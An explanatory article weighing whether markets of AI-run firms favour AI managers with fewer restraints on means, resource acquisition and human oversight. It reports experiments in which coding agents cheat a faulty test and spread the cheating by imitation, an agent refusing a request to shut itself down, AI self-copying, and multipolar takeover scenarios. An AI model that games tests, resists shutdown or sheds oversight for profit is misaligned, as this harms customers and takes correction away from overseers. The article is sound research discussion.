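# Whether competition among AI-run firms favours less constrained, more expansionist AI managers

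## What an AI-run firm is and what the claim says

An AI-run firm is a business, whoever owns it, in which an AI system makes most of the operating and strategic decisions, such as what to sell, what to charge and whom to hire. The AI manager is that system, including the underlying model, its instructions and its tools, since a change to any of these changes how the firm behaves. A handful of such firms exist, all small and most of them experiments.

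Some researchers expect that if AI-run firms become common and compete with one another, the market will favour AI managers that accept fewer restrictions, acquire resources more aggressively or defer less to people. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because firms with such managers would grow faster than the rest and eventually hold most of the capital. If so, careful design by one developer or owner would achieve little, since the careful firms would become a shrinking part of the economy. Sceptics reply that markets select too weakly for this to happen, or that law, reputation and agreements among firms reverse the advantage.

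### AI-run firms in 2026

Project Vend began in 2025 as a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI agents (models that act through tools such as email and a web browser) in charge of real businesses. A Claude model nicknamed Claudius found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the first version lost money, and employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. The second phase used newer models and added a customer database, an inventory list showing what each item had cost, and an AI "CEO", Seymour Cash, that set targets for Claudius. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business spread to New York and London.

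People still controlled the spending. Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that Claudius had to check with a human before each purchase. Staff also stepped in when it made mistakes. Claudius and Seymour Cash were both ready to agree to a fixed-price contract for onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Other early agents did no better than the first Claudius. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its team. The vending business then improved quickly. By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that humans could run it much better (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026).

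Andon Labs has since tried harder businesses. For Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, it signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. The dismissal in the title shows how Luna and the lab's staff divide decisions. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so Andon's staff told it to look up the policy and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The lab legally employs everyone in the shop.

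Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers. An SFGate reporter, excerpted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), thought people still rubber-stamped whatever Luna decided. The reporter's description is more accurate, at least for the dismissal. The reporter also found that Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and that revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

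Andon's café in Stockholm has done no better. Its manager is Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini model. People gave Mona a $21,000 budget and a short brief to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details alone. Mona secured permits, advertised jobs and opened accounts with wholesalers, but by May 2026, about a month after opening, it had spent over $16,000 and taken in $5,700, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In November the café still made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days the model's running costs matched or exceeded revenue, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026).

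The best financial results come from software businesses. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, bought three small online firms and handed them to Steve-001, a network of AI agents, to run. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that when Skyfall announced the system in November 2026, one firm's monthly revenue had risen by 127.7% and another's was still 3% below its level at purchase. The third had been under Steve for only a week. Skyfall says revenue at the weaker firm had been falling for five years and has now stabilised. These figures come from the vendor and cover only two firms over little more than two months, with no comparison to similar firms run by humans, so they're weak evidence that Steve caused the growth.

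Steve also has a human owner, who sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. Before Steve acts, a separate program checks the proposed action against the owner's rules and some learned ones, then assigns it to one of four levels: run it, run it and notify the owner, ask for approval, or block it. An owner might let Steve refund up to $30 without asking but require approval for anything larger.

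Andon's shop and café come closest to the definition of an AI-run firm, and both lose money. Steve-001 is a borderline case because its owner still makes the largest decisions. Competition has not yet determined which of these businesses survive. A lab can keep a loss-making café open for as long as the experiment interests it, so the café's survival doesn't show that it can compete. The claim is about a later stage, when AI managers are good enough that owners use them to make money and many such firms compete for the same customers.

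### One claim for each restraint

A restraint is a restriction on the means an AI manager may use, a limit on the resources it acquires, or deference to human oversight. Human oversight is people's power to review, correct or stop the manager's decisions. A firm is restrained if its manager observes the restraint in question and unrestrained if it does not. Because a firm can be restrained in one respect but not another, there are three claims, one for each restraint. Each claim is that among AI-run firms that differ only in that restraint, those without it grow faster, and that the difference lasts long enough for them to end up with most of the market's capital.

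The growth advantage is the part of the difference in growth that is due to the restraint alone. It's hard to observe. Claudius became more profitable between phases, but its model, tools and instructions all changed, so no one can work out the effect of a single restraint from its record.

The claim about means is that a manager free to mislead customers, break promises or exploit loopholes earns more than a constrained one, and so has more to reinvest. Project Vend offers some support for a mild version. Anthropic suspected that many of Claudius's troubles came from its training to be helpful, which led it to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Luna was also lenient. It gave the employee who kept arriving late months of warnings and extra training, and Petersson thought a human boss would have dismissed the worker much sooner. Yet one of the most useful changes at Claudius's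 shop was an added restriction. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and the quotes became realistic, although customers then paid more and waited longer. So the claim has to be about restrictions that protect other people at the firm's expense, not about all restrictions.

The claim about acquisition is that a manager that keeps taking on capital, computing power, customers or rival businesses outgrows one that stops at some limit. This is partly true by definition, since a firm that reinvests everything grows faster than an equally profitable firm that pays out some of its earnings. But expansion may not keep paying for itself. Anthropic judged that pressure from above to expand was not much help to Claudius and may have hindered it. Seymour Cash had urged Claudius to "build the empire" and set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 when the shop had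 taken $2,649.

On oversight, the claim is that managers which wait for human approval lose to managers which don't, because approval takes time and people sometimes refuse profitable plans. But overseers also catch errors, as the employee who knew about the onion law did. It also matters whom a manager defers to. In a contest to name the CEO agent, one Anthropic employee alleged, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggestion. Claudius ended up announcing that the colleague was the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take control back. Lichtenberg reported that another Andon agent, Vendo, refused when a member of Fortune's staff asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. That could be resistance to shutdown, but it could equally be sound security, since the request came from a user who was trying to break the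 system. Deference to oversight therefore means deference to the people who have authority over the firm, because a manager that obeys everyone is easy to rob.

Some of the three claims can be true while others are false. Where courts punish fraud heavily, for example, a firm may lose by letting its AI manager use unscrupulous methods but still gain by freeing it from oversight, because courts don't fine firms merely for deciding quickly.

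### Three routes to the same outcome

Market selection is the change in an industry's make-up that occurs when some kinds of firm grow and others shrink or close. It can happen even if no firm changes its behaviour. It requires only that firms differ, that these differences last for some time, and that they affect growth.

Adaptation occurs when existing firms change their own behaviour. Steve already does this on a small scale. According to Skyfall AI, Steve tried several styles of customer email, compared the results and rewrote its instructions around the best performers. If slightly misleading emails had performed best, this process could have gradually led Steve to use them without any firm closing, unless the owner's rules prevented it.

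Owners can also choose less constrained AI managers deliberately, before the market has rewarded anyone for it. In July 2026, Skyfall planned to double an acquired firm's revenue in six months while gradually reducing human involvement (Gil 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*). Y Combinator's company profile, *Andon Labs*, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide "a mirage". Andon says it wants to research other ways of controlling AI, so this isn't a clear case of an owner trading safety for profit, but it does show that owners can have reasons of their own to remove human oversight.

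The routes differ greatly in speed. Market selection needs years of unequal growth, whereas an owner can rewrite a manager's instructions in an afternoon. Evidence that markets select slowly therefore counts against market selection but not against the other two routes. How easily a restraint can be changed also depends on where it comes from. Claudius could not pay for goods because it lacked a tool, which Anthropic could have supplied at any time. Its eagerness to please came from the model's training, which an ordinary shopkeeper who rents the model cannot redo.

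### From Alchian to automated firms

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), by the economist Armen Alchian, is a classic statement of the idea that markets select conduct nobody planned. Economists assumed that firms maximise profit, and critics objected that managers facing an uncertain future cannot know which action would do so. Alchian replied that the theory does not require this knowledge, because firms that make profits for any reason survive and firms that make losses disappear. The survivors therefore behave roughly as if someone had planned well. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the travellers still moving will be, without assuming that any of them had foresight. Alchian also gave imitation a large role, since firms copy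 whatever seems to have worked for others.

On this argument, markets favour whatever conduct is profitable under the conditions of the time, so a change in the law can change which conduct survives. Firms also need only make a profit to survive, not maximise it, so a firm with a restrained AI manager can survive even if it earns less than its rivals.

"Grow or die" is the stronger claim that covering costs is not enough, because a firm that grows more slowly than its rivals will eventually go out of business. For that to happen, something must turn slow growth into losses. Larger rivals may buy supplies more cheaply and spread the cost of their AI systems over more sales, then cut prices until the smaller firm loses money. They may also outbid it for sites or computing power, or buy it outright. Without such a mechanism, the slower firm stays in business with a shrinking share of a growing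 market.

Later writers applied this kind of reasoning to AI. Dan Hendrycks made the general evolutionary case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), and Andrew Critch had already described how the process might unfold among firms in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In Critch's main story, technology companies sell software that first assists managers and later replaces them. The more automated firms strike deals and deliver faster, so they take business from firms that still rely on people. They begin to trade mostly with one another, in chains too fast and complex for human boards or regulators to follow, and each pursues something close to maximum production. Shareholders prosper for a time, but the firms eventually use up resources that people, unlike machines, need to live.

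No one steers this process, and no single AI system has to be hostile to people. Critch calls it a "robust agent-agnostic process" because if any one firm is removed, another takes its place, so the outcome hardly depends on who takes part. The managers in the story need not lie or cheat, so it mainly illustrates the claims about acquisition and oversight. Critch presents a scenario and does not measure how large the growth advantage would be, though much depends on its size.

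### An invented market

In a hypothetical market with 100 units of capital, restrained firms hold 90 units and grow at a fixed 10% a year, while unrestrained firms hold 10 and grow at a fixed 14%. The example assumes that the lack of restraint accounts for the entire growth advantage of four percentage points a year.

After one year the restrained firms have 99 units and the unrestrained firms have 11.4, so the unrestrained share has risen from 10% to about 10.3%. No firm has failed, and the restrained firms are richer than before. If the owners of firms with 5 of the 90 restrained units had loosened their managers on the first day, the unrestrained share would have risen to 15% before any difference in growth had an effect.

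Most of the dispute is about these numbers. Those who accept the claim think the 14% figure is accurate for at least one of the restraints and will last. Sceptics doubt that the gap exists, or expect fines, lost customers and refused contracts to reduce the 14% to 10% or below.

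## Checking whether AI-run firms can evolve

Unrestrained firms in the invented market grow faster than their rivals, and the example assumes that they also stay unrestrained from one year to the next. If a firm stopped being unrestrained whenever it changed managers or opened a branch, its faster growth would do little to increase the share of capital under unrestrained management. So it makes sense to check whether firms can evolve before asking how large the growth advantage is.

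### Variation, heredity and unequal propagation

To judge whether a population can evolve, most writers on the subject use three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Its members must differ (variation), later members must resemble the ones they came from (heredity), and some variants must survive and multiply more than others (unequal propagation). Theorists still argue about the details, but according to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), most of them accept these conditions as a reasonable summary. The conditions don't refer to genes or living things, so they can be applied to firms.

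Human-run firms easily meet two of the conditions, because they differ in almost everything they do, and some attract capital and imitators while others close. AI-run firms will also fare unequally, but they may differ less because many owners will rent the same few models. Owners can still give the same model different instructions, tools and spending limits, which may create enough variation for selection to work.

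Firms mostly grow rather than reproduce, which makes them unusual members of a Darwinian population. But the simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* suggest that a population can change through selection even if its members never reproduce. Growth alone can shift market share, because a firm that doubles in size and keeps its trait doubles the capital managed that way. Heredity starts to matter when the firm opens branches, replaces its management or attracts imitators.

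The Price equation quantifies this. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is a member's growth factor divided by the average growth factor. In the invented market, unrestrained firms score 1 and restrained firms score 0, and firms are weighted by capital. Average growth is 10.4%, so relative fitness is 1.14/1.104, or about 1.033, for unrestrained firms and about 0.996 for restrained ones. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.036, or about 0.0033, which equals the first-year rise in the unrestrained share of about a third of a percentage point.

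The equation holds in this form only if the trait passes on intact. Suppose that each year new executives with different ideas bring 4% of the unrestrained firms' capital under restrained management, and that none moves the other way. Unrestrained capital then grows by only 9.4% a year (1.14 × 0.96 = 1.094), less than the restrained firms' 10%, so its share shrinks even though it grew four percentage points faster before these transfers.

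### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known case that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions, and that the result will be bad for people, comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It has five premises:

1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ, because users want different things and some will set looser rules than others.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers customise existing agents and reuse their designs and data, and because agents imitate each other.
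3. Some agents will spread faster than others, because people adopt and copy them more.
4. Competition between companies and between states will weaken the safety measures that could otherwise steer this process.
5. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the special circumstances in which it produces altruism will mostly be missing for AI.

The conclusion is that the most influential AI agents will be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building altruistic ones. An agent is selfish in this sense if it behaves in ways that spread its own design at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to.

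Hendrycks also gives a reason to expect selection against restraint in particular. An agent told "never break the law" has fewer options than one told to avoid getting caught, or to accept the risk when the profit exceeds the fine. The less constrained agent may behave lawfully nearly all the time and still come out ahead on the few occasions when breaking the law is profitable. This assumes that having the extra options doesn't hurt the firm. If customers or lenders can tell which managers are free to cheat, the firm may lose more from that freedom than it gains.

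The premises about variation, resemblance and unequal spread are very likely true, but they are weak, since sheepdog breeding satisfies all three. The argument depends mostly on the claims that competition erodes human steering and that selection favours selfishness. To support the first claim, Hendrycks cites the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect, while deep learning systems learned on their own and became much harder to understand. This history shows that developers will give up a safety property for better performance, but not that careful developers went out of business or that anything selected for selfishness.

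Another difference is that Hendrycks writes about AI agents, whereas the claim about AI-run firms is about which firms end up with the capital. A model can spread through an industry because its supplier sells it cheaply to every firm, without any firm outgrowing the others.

### Why human-run firms copy badly

The classic argument that firms don't evolve comes from *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, a blog post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007). He accepts that corporations compete, have limited resources, sometimes spin off new firms and sometimes die, but he questions how closely the new firms resemble their parents. Much of a firm's character comes from a few senior people, and "CEOs cannot divide themselves by fission". If a firm's great-great-grandchildren no longer resemble it, selection can build on at most about four generations of results, because the effects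 of anything earlier have been lost.

DNA copies itself far more accurately than corporations do, with about one error per hundred million bases per generation. A gene with a 3% advantage can therefore last through the 768 generations it needs to spread, and other genes that depend on it can then arise. Yudkowsky estimates that even if corporations copied themselves perfectly, they would have gone through at most ten generations so far.

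Yudkowsky accepts that markets weed out incompetent firms, but uses a comparison with stars to distinguish this from evolution. Stars that explode soon after forming are less likely to be seen, so the visible stars have been selected for longevity. But stars don't pass on their longevity, and nobody expects them to contain intricate mechanisms for burning longer. Similarly, the complicated features of firms come from human design, and bankruptcy adds only a little information about which designs worked.

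Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* reaches a similar view. Firms differ widely and persistently in efficiency, so if the best could copy themselves, the descendants of one superb company should by now have taken over industry after industry, which hasn't happened. Spun-off divisions often lack whatever made the parent company good, and a company may not even stay the same as it ages. Branwen concludes that corporations have variation and selection but not replication. Bankruptcy also provides little information about how to improve a firm, because it shows only that the firm became insolvent, not which of its millions of decisions were to blame.

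One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that firms can imitate each other without reproducing. Another replied that imitation is slower than people think, and that few American companies had adopted statistical quality control after decades of promotion.

Another comment on the post describes self-copying nanorobots with a circuit that stops them multiplying. If one lost the circuit through a mutation, its descendants could overrun everything after a single step of selection, without evolving any new complex structure. Removing a restraint from an AI manager is a similar change. It may require deleting only one sentence from its instructions, whereas an efficient logistics system takes years to build. Yudkowsky's argument therefore counts heavily against the idea that markets evolve intricate new firms, but much less against the idea that they favour firms that have lost a restraint. For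 markets to favour such firms, though, the restraint has to stay missing, and in a human-run firm the next chief executive may restore it.

### Copying a firm whose manager is software

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts Branwen's diagnosis and argues that automation removes the obstacle. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines companies in which AI does all the work, including management. An owner could then copy the best engineer a thousand times, with all the judgement and unwritten know-how that a human takes decades to acquire. The owner could also copy teams that work well together, or the whole firm. An investor could make a hundred copies of an AI equivalent of Elon Musk and give each $100 million to start a company in a different industry. Patel therefore regards evolvability as the deepest difference between AI-run and human-run firms.

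Patel describes the essay as loose speculation and puts the chance that it is roughly right at 25%. The essay is also about AI that can do almost anything a person can. The shops and cafés that AI managers run today are only partly software. Copying Luna's instructions and records would take minutes, but the copy would lack Luna's three-year lease, staff and San Francisco location. Patel also expects firms to guard their models and data closely once these are what make the firms valuable. In Patel's example, General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers and still lack Tesla's self-driving model. Exact copying would then happen mostly among businesses with the same owner, and rivals could only imitate them.

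The claim about restraint, though, doesn't require copying the whole firm. An instruction such as "never mislead a customer", or the lack of one, can be copied perfectly. An owner who opens a second shop with the same model and instructions gets a manager with the same restraints, which no one could promise of a second human manager. The 4% leak in the invented market could therefore fall close to zero.

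Perfect copying preserves restraint as faithfully as the lack of it, so it doesn't favour either by itself. It can even stop evolution, because selection needs differences to work on. Yudkowsky made this point about nanodevices, which would hardly evolve if their builders encrypted the instructions so that any altered copy failed. An owner who locked a manager's instructions in a similar way could keep a restraint in place through any number of branches. But a supplier can break heredity by withdrawing a model, which forces every firm that rents it to switch to another.

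### Twenty agents in a simulated market

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built a population that meets Lewontin's conditions. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and the five-digit numbers changed from round to round. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

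Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. Another had no fine for errors but charged one unit for each token (a short chunk of text) that the agent wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". They didn't tell the agents about the payment rules or give them any memory or feedback, so no agent could plan how to succeed.

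A third, neutral condition had no money. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of other agents, also picked at random. This showed how far prompts drift when the model rewrites them without selection. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
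| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In runs where errors cost money, the surviving prompts included instructions to work step by step and "double-check your calculations". In runs that charged for tokens, they included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

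The fall in accuracy is the most important result, because the market neither rewarded nor penalised accuracy directly. Accuracy fell because it is a correlated trait, meaning one that changes under selection through its link to another trait the market rewards. This model gets more sums right when it writes out its working, so when the market charged for words, it selected against written working and accuracy fell too. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The link was about as strong in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model and not from the market.

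A restraint could disappear in the same way. A manager uses time and tokens when it consults its overseer, looks up a regulation or describes a product's faults in full. If owners keep whichever managers are cheapest to run, these habits could fade even though nobody intended to remove them. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test this, and nobody knows how closely any of the three restraints is tied to running costs. The sceptics also have support from the market where errors were fined. Selection spread careful behaviour there, as Alchian's argument would predict if law or customers made carelessness expensive.

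The experiment was much harsher than ordinary business. Where errors were fined, the payment rules required an agent to be right 80% of the time to break even. An agent that was right 37% of the time would lose an average of 215 units a round and be bankrupt by about the fifth round. In the market that charged for tokens, the average agent was still losing about 60 units a round at the end, and roughly a tenth of the population went bankrupt every round. Customers in that market paid in full for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten, which few real customers would do if they could check.

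The researchers also built the copying rule into the program, and used one model, one kind of task and no trade between agents. The experiment shows that selection can quickly change AI agents, including in ways nobody rewards, when failure is frequent and copying is accurate, but it can't show that real markets meet those conditions.

### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Traits can also pass between AI managers that share no ancestor. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and always failed correct code. They were instructed not to use special tricks to pass and to report any task that couldn't be done. Any agent that passed the faulty test had cheated.

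Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that could see a shared record of each other's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat and the record showed the rejection, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. In the first experiment, all the cheats were original code, so the agents had copied the strategy rather than the text.

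In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, Vaid placed one agent that always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents held the share to 12%. The networks had no bankruptcies and no copying of successful agents, so market selection did not cause these results.

Imitation could change an industry much faster than unequal growth does. If 1% of the restrained capital in the invented market switched to unrestrained management each year because managers copied a rival's successful tactic, that alone would raise the unrestrained share by about 0.9 percentage points, nearly three times the effect of faster growth.

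It is less clear whether such a change would last. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32% of those that started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate of cheating was 39%, and in the large networks every agent followed the rule on the second problem. Cheating was therefore inherited strongly within a conversation but weakly beyond it. Inheritance also depends on the model, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The agents were also teammates that could read each other's code, while rival firms usually see only each other's prices, products and apparent success.

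### Who controls the breeding

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025) make the most developed criticism of Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They grant that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows, because the result also depends on who does the selecting, which the conditions don't specify. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet many breeds became gentle because people refused to breed from the ones that bit. An animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. By this test today's AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. AI that copied itself without supervision and competed for computing power would be feral, which Boudry and Friederich agree would be very dangerous.

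They apply the same reasoning to markets. Aviation grew safer under fierce competition because passengers wanted safe flights and regulators demanded them. Security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They also doubt that technologies form neat family trees, since companies constantly borrow from each other and engineers make large, planned design changes.

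Borrowing does mix the lineages, but Vaid's experiments show that it can also spread a trait faster than descent. A bigger problem with the comparison to breeding is that the result depends on what the breeder wants. Boudry and Friederich themselves acknowledge that domesticated doesn't mean safe, because people have also bred dogs to fight. The breeder of an AI manager is the firm's owner, who usually wants profit. Such an owner has good reason to reject a manager that steals from the firm or ignores instructions, but less reason to reject one that misleads strangers or takes over rivals. The domestication argument is therefore more convincing for restraint that means obeying the owner than for restraint that protects other people.

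The dispute continued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They warned that evolvable AI may soon emerge from current trends. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommended complete and centralised human control over AI reproduction. Boudry replied in a commentary that uncontrolled evolution is a real danger but that they had overstated how close it is. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures" and finds it strange that people who worry about AI neglect it.

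Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding can go wrong even while people control it, because breeders judge complex systems by their behaviour and no amount of testing will reliably reveal a rare and catastrophic failure. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, but concede that this isn't yet a result of evolution. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, which is a reason to act early but not evidence that the danger is near.

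Their point about judging by behaviour applies to firms. An owner sees sales, costs and complaints. A manager that deceives customers without getting caught looks the same in the accounts as one that is good at selling, so an owner who dislikes deception may still breed from the deceptive manager. An industry of AI-run firms also fits neither scenario well, because each owner is a breeder but nobody breeds the industry as a whole. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction is hard to use in regulation until someone turns it into measurable thresholds, and the mixed case of firms supports them.

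In their 2026 article *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*, Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao object to the focus on motives. The simulated market fits their view, because its silent calculators gave useless answers without wanting anything for themselves. The claim about AI-run firms doesn't require selfish managers either, only that managers lack a restraint and their firms grow as a result.

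The economist Tyler Cowen has pressed people who predict disaster from AI to produce a formal model instead of prose. The Price equation and a leak rate already make a small model of market selection. In this model, the outcome depends on the growth advantage and on how well firms keep their traits, but it takes both numbers as given. A proper answer to Cowen would derive the growth advantage from how firms compete, as the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes have tried to do for machines that favour making more machines.

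### Change mistaken for selection

The most common mistake in this debate is to assume that when AI systems change in a competitive setting, competition selected the change. In the simulated market's neutral condition, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without any selection, perhaps because the model tends to write fuller instructions whenever it rewrites a prompt. With only ten runs, the rise could also be chance. If the researchers had run only the market that fined errors, they might have credited selection with the entire 57-point gain there. An earlier study of cooperation among AI agents by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had no neutral condition, and they acknowledged that they couldn't rule out this kind of drift.

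In real industries, other changes can also be mistaken for market selection. When a supplier updates a model, the conduct of every firm that rents it can change overnight. Owners can loosen the restraints on their managers because they have read that a competitor did. In the earlier case where owners of 5 restrained units loosen those restraints on the first day, the unrestrained share rises from 10% to about 15.5% after a year. The owners' decision accounts for 5 of those 5.5 percentage points, but someone who saw only the total rise might take it as proof of strong selection. To separate selection from such changes, an observer would need to know which firms were unrestrained at the start, which ones switched, and how much each of them grew.

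## Estimating how fast markets replace one kind of firm with another

Even an observer who could separate market selection from owners' choices would still need to know how fast selection works. The replicator equation, which both biologists and economists use, gives the speed for any set of growth rates. A type's share of the market rises in proportion to the share it already has and to the gap between its growth rate and the market's average. In symbols,

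Δsᵢ = sᵢ × (gᵢ − ḡ) / (1 + ḡ)

Here sᵢ is the share of capital that type i holds, gᵢ is its growth rate, ḡ is the average growth rate weighted by share, and Δsᵢ is the change in its share over one year. In the invented market, the unrestrained type's share rises in the first year by 0.1 × (0.14 − 0.104) / 1.104, or about 0.0033. This is a third of a percentage point, the same result as from the Price equation.

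The share of unrestrained firms rises slowly at first because there are few of them. It rises fastest, by 0.9 percentage points a year, when the two types are about equal. Growth then slows because unrestrained firms have to beat the market average to gain share, and they now make up most of that average.

### A takeover in 62 years or 62 months

The length of a takeover is easier to calculate from the ratio of unrestrained to restrained capital, which grows by a factor of 1.14/1.10, or about 1.036, each year. To go from 1:9 to 1:1, the ratio has to grow ninefold, which takes ln 9 / ln(1.14/1.10), or about 62 years. Another 62 years would bring the unrestrained firms to 90% of the market. The restrained firms keep growing throughout this example, and by the time their market share has fallen to 50%, their capital has grown more than 300-fold.

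The result is very sensitive to the growth advantage. In every row of the table below, restrained firms grow at 10% a year and unrestrained firms start with 10% of the capital.

| Growth of unrestrained firms | Their share after 10 years | Years until they hold half |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 10.8% | 243 |
| 12% | 11.7% | 122 |
| 14% | 13.7% | 62 |
| 20% | 21.0% | 25 |
| 30% | 37.1% | 13 |

The time needed also depends on the starting share. At the original growth rates, unrestrained firms that began with 1% of the capital would need about 129 years to reach half of it, and firms that began with 30% would need about 24 years.

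If the ratio grew by the same factor every month, the takeover would last 62 months, or just over five years. People who expect AI to speed up the economy sometimes imagine a takeover at about this speed. It would require the unrestrained firms' capital to gain about 54% a year on that of their rivals, and AI managers wouldn't achieve that just by making decisions faster, such as by changing prices every hour.

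### Efficient firms barely outgrow the rest

Nobody has measured how much any of the three restraints affects the growth of AI-run firms. Economists have measured how productivity affects firms' growth, usually defining productivity as value added (revenue minus the cost of bought-in inputs) per worker. Most theories of competition predict that more productive firms will outgrow the others. If even productivity has little effect on growth, a restraint that costs a firm a small part of its profits probably wouldn't have a much larger one.

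Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, studied Italian and French manufacturers with at least 20 employees, over periods of about 15 years ending in 2004. Differences in productivity typically accounted for less than 5% of the variance in sales growth. More productive firms were clearly more profitable, but profitability also accounted for only about 5% of the variance in growth in most industries. Even when the researchers averaged each firm's figures over four or five years to allow for slower effects, they couldn't distinguish the link between productivity and growth from zero in about half of the industries.

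*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015), a larger study, found a somewhat stronger link between productivity and sales growth. It covered 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States from 2000 to 2007. In the typical industry, productivity accounted for 14% to 19% of the variance in sales growth, depending on the country. Selection was no stronger in the US and UK, where one might expect fiercer competition, than in France and Germany.

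Almost all of this effect came from changes in productivity. A firm that became more productive grew faster that year, but a firm that had long been more productive than its rivals didn't keep outgrowing them. In the typical industry, a 1% rise in productivity went with about 0.2% more sales in the same year, and the previous year's productivity had an equal and opposite effect. On these figures, a firm that became 20% more productive and stayed that way would gain about 4% in sales once and then grow no faster than before. If dropping a restraint worked like this, the unrestrained share of the invented market would rise from 10% to about 10.4% and stop there.

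This is better evidence against fast selection than the small shares of variance are. Growth rates within an industry have a standard deviation of around 20 percentage points in France and 40 in the UK. With the French figure, restraint in the invented market would account for only about 0.4% of the variance in growth, yet the unrestrained firms would still take half the market in 62 years. Luck makes it hard to predict how any one firm will do, but in a large market it mostly averages out. The takeover depends on the average difference in growth between the two kinds of firm, and among these manufacturers a lasting lead in productivity made almost no difference to average growth.

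Dosi and colleagues suggest that some market selection may not show up in their data. Fiat and Ferrari both make cars, but a small Fiat doesn't compete with a Ferrari, so comparing the two firms' productivity shows little about which is winning. Each firm may still face strong competition within its own part of the market. Two AI-run shops on the same street that differ only in how constrained their managers are would compete directly, so a productivity gap between them could matter more than the study's averages imply.

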